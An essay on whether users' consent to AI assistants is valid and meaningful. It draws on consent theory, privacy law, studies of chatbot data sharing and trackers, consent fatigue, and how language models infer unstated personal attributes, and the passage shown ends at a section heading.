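# Meaningful consent when people use highly capable AI

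## What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. Patients give it to surgeons, hosts give it to dinner guests, and users of online services supposedly give it to the companies that handle their data. Philosophers call consent valid when it succeeds in giving that permission. The conditions for validity have been studied in medical ethics since the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and in privacy law since the 1990s. AI assistants have made it harder to say when consent is valid, because a capable model can infer a good deal about people that they never typed.

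*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks OpenAI's ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She does not describe her job, her relationship with her manager, or her health. The model can plausibly infer something about all three from general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their superiors. Suppose Alice clicked "agree" without reading the terms when she opened her account. Has she permitted the company to draw these conclusions about her, to keep them, or to pass them on?

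Memory is what an assistant stores from earlier conversations and uses again, such as Alice's remark that she woke up with a fever. Inference goes beyond the stored facts to a conclusion she did not state, such as that she has a lasting illness. Monteiro and colleagues point out that people may accept an assistant storing facts about them but still object to the conclusions it draws.

### What consent changes

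In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd describes promising and consenting as seemingly magical powers. A promise creates an obligation for the person who makes it, while consent creates rights for someone else. *Murky Consent* (2024), by the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, quotes her line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Consent changes the rights and duties of the people involved, even when the physical act is the same.

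The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2018) write in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that a person's act is valid consent to something if and only if she waives her right against it by performing that act. The waiver is usually narrow. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not allowed anyone else to put a needle in her arm, or allowed the doctor to hug her.

Consent applies less neatly to Alice's case than to an injection or entry to a home, because a model can infer something about her health without touching her or anything she owns. Privacy law still relies on consent in the same way. Solove calls consent a "golden ticket" because it gives a company wide power to collect, use and disclose personal data that it might otherwise have no right to handle. It therefore matters a great deal whether the consent is valid.

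### The conditions of valid consent

Bioethicists commonly hold that consent is valid if and only if it meets five conditions. Bromwich and Millum set them out in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (2013): the person must have the capacity to consent, her decision must be voluntary, the other party must disclose the relevant information, she must sufficiently understand the act, and she must do something that indicates her consent.

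Capacity includes the ability to decide on the basis of reasons. Someone with dementia may lack capacity if he cannot retain what a doctor has told him about a procedure. Alice would normally still have capacity if she had a fever.

Voluntariness is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent* gives the usual definition of coercion, which is roughly that someone threatens to make a person seriously worse off than she is, or than she is entitled to be, to get her to agree. A company that turns away anyone who rejects its terms makes no such threat, and Alice can write the email herself. Some philosophers think a lack of decent alternatives also undermines voluntariness, as when a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. But by that reasoning a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with dreadful side effects could not validly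 agree to take it, which is absurd. One solution is to count consent as involuntary only when the offer itself unfairly limits a person's options. By that test Alice agreed freely, though the answer might change if her employer required all staff to write through the assistant. Solove is more skeptical and cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who doubts that people choose freely when refusing would cut them off from social and commercial life. Deception and manipulation can also undermine voluntariness.

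Philosophers also disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or a behaviour. In medical practice, consent requires some behaviour, though it can be enough for a patient to hold out her arm when the nurse shows her the needle. Silence can count as consent where a convention gives it that meaning. Alice's click is a clearer signal than a held-out arm or silence, so if something is wrong with her consent, the problem is most likely with disclosure or understanding.

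### Must people understand everything they ought to be told?

On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view in *Informed Consent* (2021), the facts a researcher must disclose are the same facts a participant must understand. The researcher has to disclose them because the participant has to understand them, and consent is invalid if either requirement isn't met. The main codes of research ethics support this view. For example, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences lists 26 items of information that researchers must provide and tells them to make sure that participants have understood. The view is natural because telling people things seems pointless if it doesn't matter whether they understand.

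People often consent without understanding what they are agreeing to. In a 2001 survey of US cancer patients enrolled in trials, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proven the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. If valid consent requires understanding, as the standard view holds, a large share of medical research goes ahead without it, yet hardly anyone has reacted as if that were so. One expert panel agreed on the facts that people must understand before they donate samples to a biobank. Many panel members wavered when they were told that a third of potential donors had missed some of these facts even after a review and a retest. On several items, more than 30% of the members would not exclude a donor who had failed to understand.

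That reaction could be mere complacency, so Millum and Bromwich argue from a pair of cases. In both, a researcher is testing a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first case, she knows only about A and B, through no fault of her own. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant understands her and agrees. In the second case, she also knows about C but conceals it, and everything else stays the same. The participant hears the same words, understands them equally well, and is equally able to protect his interests. Yet his consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, so his understanding cannot account for the difference.

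A defender of the standard view can reply that participants must understand whatever the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. This gives the right verdicts, but only by stipulation. If understanding matters because it lets people protect their interests, there is no reason the amount they need should match what a particular researcher happens to know.

Millum and Bromwich's own explanation is that someone who withholds a relevant fact exerts illegitimate control, because she determines what the other person gets to consider and so takes over a decision that was his to make. Good intentions do not make this control legitimate. In 1963 researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients and avoided the word "cancer" so as not to alarm them. Bromwich and Millum regard this as a model case of benevolent "fraudulent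 disclosure". Their later paper turns the idea of illegitimate control into a test, under which the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if and only if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

How a researcher discloses the risks also matters. If she explains them in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls his decision as much as if she had said nothing. The same is true, though less obviously, if she has seen the data on how participants misread consent forms and doesn't change how she explains the risks. She owes the participant a fair opportunity to understand, but whether he takes it is up to him.

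Consent requires less understanding on this account. A person must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient mishears this as a question about highway traffic, his "yes" is not consent. But a person does not have to understand the risks or purpose of what he consents to. For example, people can validly lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it.

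This leads Bromwich and Millum to defend the consent of someone much like Alice. Dawn has asthma and has decided to join a study that offers free medication and up to $260. She gets a readable consent form but gives up on it within two minutes. At the hospital she is too embarrassed to admit this, so she says it all seems straightforward and signs. If the form and the doctor gave her a fair opportunity to understand the study, her consent may be valid, even though not reading the form made her more likely to decide badly.

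Many readers will find that standard too weak, at least when the stakes are high. Millum and Bromwich consider Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that involves opening his skull and implanting a device in his brain. They agree that enrolling him may be wrong even if his consent is valid, because researchers also have a duty of care to promote good decisions, which grows with what the participant stands to lose.

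### Dougherty's alternative

*Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), by the philosopher Tom Dougherty, also rejects the standard view, but bases the requirement to disclose on a duty to help. Anyone who seeks consent owes the other person reasonable assistance in deciding, and cannot rely on consent that resulted from failing to provide that assistance. If a physician does not mention that removing the prostate causes sterility, and the patient would have refused had he known, the physician cannot rely on the signed consent form. The duty extends only to what one could reasonably know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn of the danger, because nobody had discovered it, but a researcher who did so in 2000, aware of the danger, would have had one.

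Dougherty thinks that Millum and Bromwich rely too heavily on the idea of control. A researcher might hand out no information sheets because she believes that participants never read them. She has failed in her duty, but it is odd to say that she controls or defrauds anyone. Millum and Bromwich could answer that their definition of fraudulent disclosure requires only a knowing omission, not bad intent, so the disagreement is partly about what "fraudulent" means. Software companies likewise have good reason to believe that users skip the terms, but on either theory that belief does not excuse the companies from explaining them.

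This does not mean that users must read what is disclosed to them. Under Dougherty's "Voluntary Ignorance Principle", a person can choose not to learn some facts, once the other party has properly disclosed them, without invalidating her consent. Dougherty's example is the box people tick to declare that they have read the terms and conditions. When the terms are of reasonable length, Dougherty writes, "we assume responsibility for our ignorance". By this principle, Dawn's and Alice's consent can still be valid.

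Dougherty's real disagreement with Millum and Bromwich concerns grave risks. He imagines a refugee trapped under a shelled building and a medic who shares no language with him. Pulling him out carries a 50% risk of paralysis. If the medic waits for engineers, they can rescue him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills him. A supporting beam would hold up the structure but crush his foot. The medic can convey by gesture only that she proposes to move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. Although she has explained all she can, Dougherty denies that the thumbs-up is valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. Dougherty holds that the medic must act in the refugee's best interests, as she would if he were unconscious.

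Dougherty concludes from this that valid consent requires understanding the major risks and benefits and the alternatives, however well the other party has behaved. A rough understanding can be enough. A patient who cannot understand the nature of a side effect may still validly consent to the risk if she knows roughly how likely and how bad it is.

Millum and Bromwich could accept that the medic needs more than a thumbs-up but attribute this to her duty of care. The dispute is therefore over whether ignorance of a grave risk makes the permission itself defective or is a reason for caution towards someone who has given permission. Dougherty has a good argument that it makes the permission defective. Consent given at gunpoint is invalid even when the gunman is a third party whom the doctor cannot stop, so consent can fail through no fault of the person who receives it. If a lack of freedom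 can invalidate consent in this way, a lack of knowledge presumably can too. Dougherty words the underlying principle so that it applies only when the person relying on the consent knows that the other was too badly placed to decide, which means it doesn't invalidate every agreement that turns out to involve an undiscovered danger.

### What Alice agreed to

On the standard view, Alice's consent is invalid because she understood almost nothing of what the company had to tell her. By the same standard, almost everyone else who opened an account this way also gave invalid consent.

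Alice's click is more likely to count as valid consent under Millum and Bromwich's theory, within limits. She knows that she is agreeing to something and how to refuse. What she agrees to depends on what she and the company have communicated to each other. In one of Millum and Bromwich's medical cases, a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm. He has not looked at the equipment and pictures the thin needle used for blood samples, but she uses a much larger one for a muscle biopsy. If he took her to mean any medical needle, Millum and Bromwich hold that he consented to the large one, even though its size surprised him. If he thought she meant only the thin kind while she meant the large one, communication failed and he did not validly consent to any needle. Likewise, if Alice took the terms to cover whatever analysis the service involves, she has permitted inferences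 that she never pictured. If she thought they covered only drafting emails and the company meant them to cover a lasting profile of her health, she has not permitted the profile.

It also matters whether she had a fair opportunity to find out. Dawn had a short, readable form and a doctor ready to answer her questions. Online terms are different. Millum and Bromwich complain that medical consent forms have come to resemble them, with pages of dense legal language in a format that leads people to think nobody expects them to understand it. A company that mentions health inferences only in such a document, knowing how people treat it, is like the researcher who keeps using a form she knows participants misread.

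Dougherty's conditions give a more mixed result. If the terms are of reasonable length, Alice can skip the details at her own risk. But if the inferences expose her to a major risk, such as her employer learning of a chronic illness, she needs a rough idea of that risk and of her alternatives. A company that knows she is unaware of the risk cannot rely on her click. Dougherty gives no general verdict on poorly informed consent, and whether Alice's consent is valid likewise depends on what the company does with its inferences. That seems right, and Dougherty's account is the most useful of these for her case because it separates the terms she may skip from the few facts she must know.

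A company in 2026 has a weak defence if it claims that it can no more predict what its model will infer than a researcher in 1900 could have warned about radium. Monteiro and colleagues cite several studies in which models inferred sensitive attributes from users' text and images, and developers are building assistants around this ability. A company also cannot protect itself by choosing not to find out what its model infers. According to Bromwich and Millum, a researcher who chooses not to learn a fact that she has reason to think relevant also exercises illegitimate control.

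All of these arguments come from medicine, although their proponents mean them to apply more widely. In most commercial dealings, the law does not require sellers to disclose everything relevant or check that buyers understand, perhaps because people also have an interest in being spared exhausting disclosures. Opening an account looks like such a dealing. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical consent needs to be more robust when the risk is greater, the part of the body involved is more private, or the practitioner has more conflicts of interest or less supervision. If the same factors count for data, drawing conclusions about Alice's health requires more robust consent than an ordinary purchase does.

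### Two legal models

Privacy law has two main ways of deciding whether someone like Alice has consented. The predominant one in the United States is notice and choice. A company posts a privacy notice, and the law treats Alice as having agreed if she keeps using the service or does not opt out, even if she never clicked anything. Solove traces the practice to the late 1990s, when websites began to post notices voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed it and gave it some force by treating a broken promise in a notice as a deceptive trade practice. In 1998 the commission wrote that users could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen". Congress adopted the model for financial institutions in 1999, and by 2023 about a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws based on it.

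Where European data protection law relies on consent, that consent must be express. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines this as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. A box the company ticked in advance does not count. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the person may withdraw it for future processing. Alice's click is certainly an affirmative act, but it may not be specific if it covers a bundle of purposes, because the regulation requires a separate consent for each type of processing.

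Consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. A company may also process data when this is necessary to perform a contract with the person, comply with a legal obligation, protect someone's vital interests, carry out a task in the public interest, or pursue its own or a third party's legitimate interests. It could therefore handle the text of Alice's email under its contract with her, without asking for her consent. The company would find it harder to argue that storing a conclusion about her health is necessary for writing the email.

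Express consent improves on notice and choice mainly by giving better evidence that an act of consenting took place, since failing to opt out may show only inattention. But a click reveals very little about what the person understood. Solove sets a higher standard and calls consent meaningful when it is informed, free of coercion and undue manipulation, and given by people able to assess the drawbacks and benefits of consenting. Dawn's consent to the asthma study may be valid on Bromwich and Millum's account, but it would hardly be meaningful in this sense. Solove thinks most privacy consent falls short in the same way, and wants the law to treat it as "murky" consent, which gives companies only a weak and regulated licence to use data.

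Alice has the most difficulty assessing costs and benefits. She could read all the terms, under no pressure, and still be unable to weigh what she was agreeing to, because what the model can infer about her depends partly on messages she has not yet written.

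## Why notices and repeated requests fail to inform users

A privacy notice can inform someone's choice only if the company accurately describes what it does with data, and the person reads the description, understands it and uses it to decide. The company must also act on that decision. The use of privacy notices carried over from websites to AI assistants, and it fails at each of these steps.

### Writing an accurate notice

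In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined how six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) describe their use of people's chats. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened accounts to find the notices that new users see. They found 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. In nearly every case, the secondary documents described practices missing from the main policy. Amazon's main policy, for example, did not mention AI training. The researchers learned of it from a notice in the chat window of Amazon's Nova assistant.

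Companies also describe their data sharing vaguely. LeakyLM, a May 2026 report by researchers at the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid, covers outside trackers in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. Trackers are code from other companies that websites embed to measure use or target advertising. All four developers disclosed that they share data with third parties, but they used phrases such as "business partners", and none clearly told users that advertising and tracking services receive data about their conversations.

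A notice may leave out some data sharing because the company itself doesn't know about it. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI chatbot websites, found conversation titles and users' word-for-word prompts leaking to trackers. Many of these leaks seem accidental. Trackers routinely collect page titles, which is harmless on most websites, but chatbot sites often use an automatic summary of the conversation as the title.

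### Reading it

Few people read privacy policies, and the time required is a good reason not to. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American internet user would need hundreds of hours a year to read the policy of every site she visited. Web3 Foundation's *10 DÍAS PARA LEER LAS POLÍTICAS DE PRIVACIDAD DEL DÍA DIGITAL NORMAL* (2026) estimates that a British family would need over ten working days to read the small print of an ordinary digital day, though the foundation has an interest in the matter because it promotes decentralised alternatives to the big platforms.

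Cawley (2026) gives a reading time for chatbot policies alone in the headline, *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of chatbot providers' policies and 115 supplementary documents. The policies came from 11 providers and averaged about 3,346 words, 53% more than general software policies published in 2019, according to Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode*. At 250 words a minute, a policy of that length takes about 13 minutes to read. A reader might need 20 minutes if the policy were 5,000 words long or if the legal language slowed them down.

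Someone who confides in an assistant for years would have to keep reading after the first twenty minutes, because the policies change. The 74 versions average almost seven per provider, and several policies changed while King and colleagues were studying them. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents.

Policies are useful even if ordinary users ignore them. Researchers and journalists can compare them, and regulators can punish a company that breaks its published promises. This helps hold companies to account, but it does not make Alice's consent informed.

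### The transparency paradox

Suppose that Alice does read the policy. It cannot be simple and also fully describe what happens to her data, a problem that Helen Nissenbaum described in 2011 as the transparency paradox. A notice that sets out every flow of data, with all the conditions and exceptions, is too long and intricate for most people to follow. A short, plain notice is easier to read but leaves out details that could change someone's mind, such as which partners receive the data and what they may do with it.

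In 2025, King and colleagues found that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, though users could choose three or 36 months. If a human reviewer had looked at a chat, Google disconnected it from the user's account and kept it for three years. "We keep your chats for 18 months" is easy to understand, but wrong for anyone whose chat a reviewer has read. To correct it, Google would have to explain that people review chats, how it disconnects a chat from an account, and whether someone could still identify the user from the text.

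One common answer is a short summary with links to the details. This helps readers who already know which details to look for. A capable assistant could also read the whole policy for Alice and answer her questions, which would save her most of the reading time. But it could not tell her about anything the company left out of the policy, and she might hesitate to rely on an assistant owned by the company whose policy she is checking.

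The paradox is weaker when a company's practices are simple. King and colleagues mention that the Swiss company Proton keeps no logs of what users type or what its chatbot answers. A company can explain that fully in one sentence. The more ways a company uses chats, the harder it is to write a notice that is both short and honest. Chatbots are an especially hard case because people can type anything into them and rarely foresee what a model will infer from it.

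### Choosing

Users who understand the notice may still have to search for a way to refuse. All six developers in the Stanford analysis appear to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic was the exception until September 2025, using chats only from people who had opted in. OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out, but Meta and Amazon did not clearly describe one. By contrast, the companies typically leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer opts in.

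Defaults matter because most people never change them, especially when the setting affects something they cannot see. A setting's wording can also discourage people from opting out. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make users feel guilty about turning it off.

Leaving a default setting unchanged can have large effects. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user has opted out of training, and for five years otherwise. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft stated that it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them.

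The defaults had not improved by 2026. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, studied how providers use consumers' chats internally. A summary by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, lists as the study's first finding that every major provider now trains on these chats by default. It describes the overall problem as opacity, not abuse. In October, Rijo (2026) reported on a broader audit in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*. The audit also found that only six of 30 products let users block human review of their chats. Many users therefore have no choice on these points, however carefully they read the notices.

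### Acting on the choice

In May 2026 the IMDEA team also tested nine assistants to see whether refusing cookies makes any difference. Cookies are small files that let a website, or a tracker on it, recognise a browser. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a manuscript by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues dated September, reports the results for the original four assistants and for DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. According to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026), the researchers posed as users asking about a medical condition and recorded where the assistants sent data. They repeated this with guest, free and paid accounts, and either ignored the cookie banner, rejected all non-essential cookies or accepted everything.

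All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps also passed on material from the conversation, such as its web address, its title, the user's prompt or a screenshot. They often sent a persistent identifier with it, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address, which an advertising company can match to a profile it already holds. Even a title can reveal a lot. Grok titled one of the test conversations "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026). An assistant might well title Alice's conversation "Sick leave request". Zahn notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the researchers have no evidence that any recipient read the conversations.

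Rejecting cookies reduced the tracking but did not end it. Rijo reports that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after a rejection, which would be 21 of the 26 advertising and tracking services the team found on the websites. This figure does not measure how much data each service still received. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that trackers kept collecting data after a rejection at four of the nine assistants, and that paid subscriptions made no clear difference.

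Rejecting non-essential cookies on Claude stops some data sharing, but not all of it. If a user accepts all cookies, Anthropic's own servers forward records of her activity to 11 advertising and marketing platforms, and an ad blocker cannot intercept them. Rejecting non-essential cookies stops this forwarding, along with Meta's tracker and a monitoring service called Datadog. It does not stop Intercom, a customer support tool, from receiving the user's email address and the web address of each conversation she visits, even if she never opens the support window. Anthropic decides which data flows users have a choice about, and it classes Intercom's cookies as "necessary", so users cannot refuse them.

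Other services offer less choice or none. Perplexity sends users' email addresses and the addresses of their conversations to Datadog even after they refuse. Mistral gives users of Le Chat no way to refuse Intercom. The Android apps have no cookie banners, and accepting the terms of use turns everything on. Refusing seems to work best on Grok, although the evidence conflicts. LeakyLM reported that Grok sent conversation titles to Google Analytics whatever the user chose. MacSouverain reads the later study as showing that a refusal stops all such traffic from the user's own conversations on the web. Grok may have changed between the two rounds of tests.

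Someone other than the user can also make the decision. If Alice shares a link to a Grok conversation and her friend opens it, he sees the cookie banner. If he accepts, Meta and TikTok receive the conversation's title and her latest question, even if she refused the same cookies.

The team tested each combination only once, after pilot runs gave consistent results, and only in Spain. EU law requires companies to get consent before they use tracking pixels or persistent identifiers of this kind, so users elsewhere may well have less protection. *Tracking Conversations*, a separate study, found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party, and three sent the full text of conversations to Microsoft. Users can hardly check whether a company has respected their choice. Zahn quotes Aniketh Girish of the IMDEA team as saying that "most users have no way of knowing this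 is happening", because nothing in the interface would tell them.

### Consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is the decline in the attention people give each consent request as the number of requests grows. Reading each request takes effort, while the benefit is small and hard to see. If Alice accepts a cookie banner without reading it, she gets to the page at once. Any harm comes much later, if at all, and she would have trouble tracing it to that click. After a few hundred banners, she has learned that the quickest button is usually safe, and she presses it out of habit even for the rare request that deserves her attention.

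Express consent makes this worse because it interrupts people with requests, which notice and choice does not. Under the GDPR's rule that each type of processing needs its own consent, the number of requests grows with both the number of services and the number of purposes. If Alice is willing to spend ten minutes a day on these decisions, she can give five requests two minutes each, but a hundred requests only six seconds each. Agents that ask permission before they act add more requests.

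As requests multiply, a click also becomes weaker evidence of agreement, and providing that evidence was the main advantage of express consent over silence. The person may only have wanted to dismiss the banner. People refuse far more often when it takes one click than when they have to open a second menu, which suggests that many answers don't reflect settled views about tracking. According to figures from the privacy group noyb, reported by PPC Land, manipulative designs produce consent rates of up to 90%, although only 3% to 10% of users want companies to track them. If 90% of a site's visitors accept and at most 10% want tracking, at least 80% have agreed to something they did not want. That share is probably lower on most sites, because noyb campaigns against tracking and 90% is the top of its range, but it would have to be far lower for clicks to be good evidence of what people want.

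### The European Union's attempt at a remedy

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a way to reduce the number of consent requests in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have let people set their preferences once, for example in their browser. The browser would have sent a machine-readable signal to every site, and sites would have had to respect it once technical standards were ready. People could still have made a different choice for a particular site or purpose. California already recognises a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, for opting out. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported the idea as a way to reduce consent fatigue.

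A browser setting would give people one decision to think about instead of hundreds of requests to click through. They would have to decide without knowing which sites they would visit, but a carefully considered general answer is probably better than many specific ones given without thought.

Advertisers objected to the cost. A study by Implement Consulting Group for Google estimated that the signal would cut consent rates by at least 60% to 65% and cost European businesses €40 billion to €50 billion a year in advertising revenue. noyb replied that the forecast wrongly treats the signal as a universal off switch. But if the forecast is roughly right, it is also an argument against banners, because it implies that most people who now accept would refuse if refusing took no effort.

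The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, then turned against the signal. On 18 June 2026 the Council's fifth compromise text deleted Article 88b, a deletion that noyb says Germany, France and Poland had pushed for. The text kept more modest rules that require sites to let people refuse with a single click and then wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed their position. At the end of June the European Parliament had not yet taken a position on Article 88b, and the two institutions must negotiate the final law. If the Council's agreed position keeps the deletion, the signal can return only if Parliament insists on it.

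The two surviving rules would help somewhat. If someone refuses, a site that now asks on every visit could repeat the same request only about twice a year. With a hundred such sites, she could still face about two hundred requests a year.

None of this would do much about training on chats. The June text also allowed companies to treat developing AI models as a legitimate interest, subject to certain safeguards, so they would often not need consent. King and colleagues found that every developer in their sample that referred to the GDPR already claimed a legitimate interest in collecting data. Even with a browser signal, Alice would still have to find each company's training switch.

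### Notices at the moment of sending

Perhaps notices fail mainly because they come at the wrong time. Alice saw the terms when she opened her account, long before she thought of asking for sick leave. A warning shown just before she sent her message could be short, cover only that message, and give her a way to act on it.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a warning panel with ten computer science students. They built a working imitation of ChatGPT and asked the students to use it for everyday tasks, such as summarising texts and drafting emails, with material that contained personal details. The students did not know the study was about privacy. Each completed a one-hour session with the ordinary interface and, a few days later, another with the warning panel.

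The panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, physical address, social security number or date of birth. The software searched for these on the student's computer and held the message back until the student chose to proceed. The student could replace each item with a label or a false value, or make dates and addresses less precise, for example by keeping only the year of birth. The panel also had shortcuts to the ChatGPT settings for opting out of training and turning off memory.

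Without the panel, the students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. They were more aware of what they were sending when they had the panel, and did more to protect it, both through the panel and by editing messages themselves. They also made more use of the training opt-out, which earlier research had found was hard for users to discover. These results support the case for better timing, because the panel replaced a long document with a usable choice next to the information it concerned.

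The evidence is thin. Ten computer science students are a small and unusual group, and the researchers supplied the personal details rather than using the students' own. The researchers alternated the two sets of tasks but not the order of the interfaces. Every student used the panel in the second session, so some of the change may have come from practice with the interface.

Watching people use a new panel for an hour reveals little about how they will respond to it after months. If a warning appears every time they type a name, they could soon dismiss it without reading, as many do with cookie banners. Designers could reserve the warning for serious risks, but the software would then have to assess what is serious for a person it may have little information about. For example, a clinic's name may reveal a diagnosis in one message but nothing sensitive in another.

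The panel also flagged only some sensitive information. The researchers deliberately left health and financial details unflagged to see whether students would protect them unprompted. In Alice's message, the panel would have highlighted her manager's name but not her fever. A better detector could flag the fever too. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues mention a tool called CLEAR, which detects sensitive information, summarises the relevant privacy policies and uses a language model to describe possible risks. But highlighting works only on words that Alice has typed, and there may be no single word to highlight if the model might conclude that she has a chronic illness.

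The panel is most dependable when it changes the message. If Alice replaces her manager's name before sending, the company never receives it, regardless of its policy or how it treats her cookie choices. The panel's shortcuts to the settings are less dependable because the company still has to act on what she chooses there. She can also remove only details the assistant does not need, such as her manager's name in the email. To get help with a request for sick leave, she has to reveal that she wants sick leave.

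## How a model infers what a user did not say

Alice's request for help with sick leave is evidence about her health, even with every unnecessary detail removed. A colleague who hears that she is off sick again may wonder whether something is seriously wrong. A language model can make similar inferences from every message a user sends, using far more general knowledge than the colleague has.

### From stated facts to unstated ones

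Monteiro and colleagues divide the process into two steps. First, a system extracts facts that a user has stated, which assistants store as memories. In their example, the user wants help with a sick-leave note, can send some work to a client tonight, and has woken up with a fever again. The system then combines these facts with general knowledge, including how common things are in the population, to draw conclusions the user never stated. In the example, it concludes with 78% confidence that the user may feel pressure to work while she is ill. It also suggests that she may have an ongoing health problem.

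In the second step, the model relies mostly on general knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about an intersection on the way to work, where they always have to wait for a "hook turn". The comment names no place, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, identified the city. The writer could reread the comment without finding anything that looks like an address. The writer also couldn't have kept the fact about Melbourne from the model, because the model learned it from other people's text.

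### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, states how much a piece of evidence should change a probability:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

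Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users have a certain chronic illness (all the numbers are invented). Before Alice writes anything, the odds that she has it are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. She then mentions that her fever has come back. If people with the illness are ten times as likely as others to make such a remark, the odds become 10 to 49, which is a probability of 10/59, or about 17%. A month later she asks which seats on a train are nearest to the toilets. If people with the illness are eight times as likely as others to ask this, the odds become 80 to 49, and the probability is 80/129, or about 62%.

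Counting people is another way to do the same calculation. Out of 20,000 users, 400 have the illness. Suppose half of the ill users and 5% of the healthy ones mention a returning fever, which makes 200 ill people and 980 healthy ones. If 40% of those 200 and 5% of those 980 also ask about train seats, 80 ill people and 49 healthy ones have mentioned both.

Alice never disclosed an illness, and each remark is weak evidence by itself. If she had only asked about the train seats, the probability of illness would have been 14%. She could reasonably have thought each message harmless, because the risk comes from combining them. She would have noticed that risk only if she remembered, during the second conversation, what she had written in the first.

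Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the remarks are independent within each group. Among people with the illness, those who mention a fever must be just as likely as the rest to ask about seats, and the same must hold among healthy people. This condition often fails. Suppose Alice had instead said that she was exhausted, and later asked how to stay awake in meetings. Anyone who is exhausted might ask that, so the question adds little to the first remark. If, among people who say they are exhausted, those with the illness are only twice as likely to ask the question, the probability rises from 17% to 29%, not 62%. If they are no more likely to ask it, the probability stays at 17%. A system that treats overlapping remarks as independent counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low, because two symptoms may each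 have many harmless causes but rarely occur together without the illness. If people who report the first symptom are 20 times as likely to mention the second when they have the illness, the probability rises to about 80%.

A language model normally judges from patterns in its training data instead of doing this calculation, and its judgement may be better or worse than the rule would support.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such conclusions depend on a few remarks. The system uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn a person's posts into a network of linked facts. It then infers personal attributes and traces each inference back to particular posts. The researchers ran it on 93,591 comments by 208 users of the discussion site Reddit, after removing comments in which people directly stated their age or sex. It got age right for 81% of users and sex right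 for 89%. For a typical user, it cited only about 3% of their posts as evidence. Given only the cited posts, a model still recovered the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of posts chosen at random.

A person might therefore protect herself by editing a few posts instead of deleting them all. But she would have to know which posts to edit, and Khan and colleagues needed a language model to find them.

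### How often models are right

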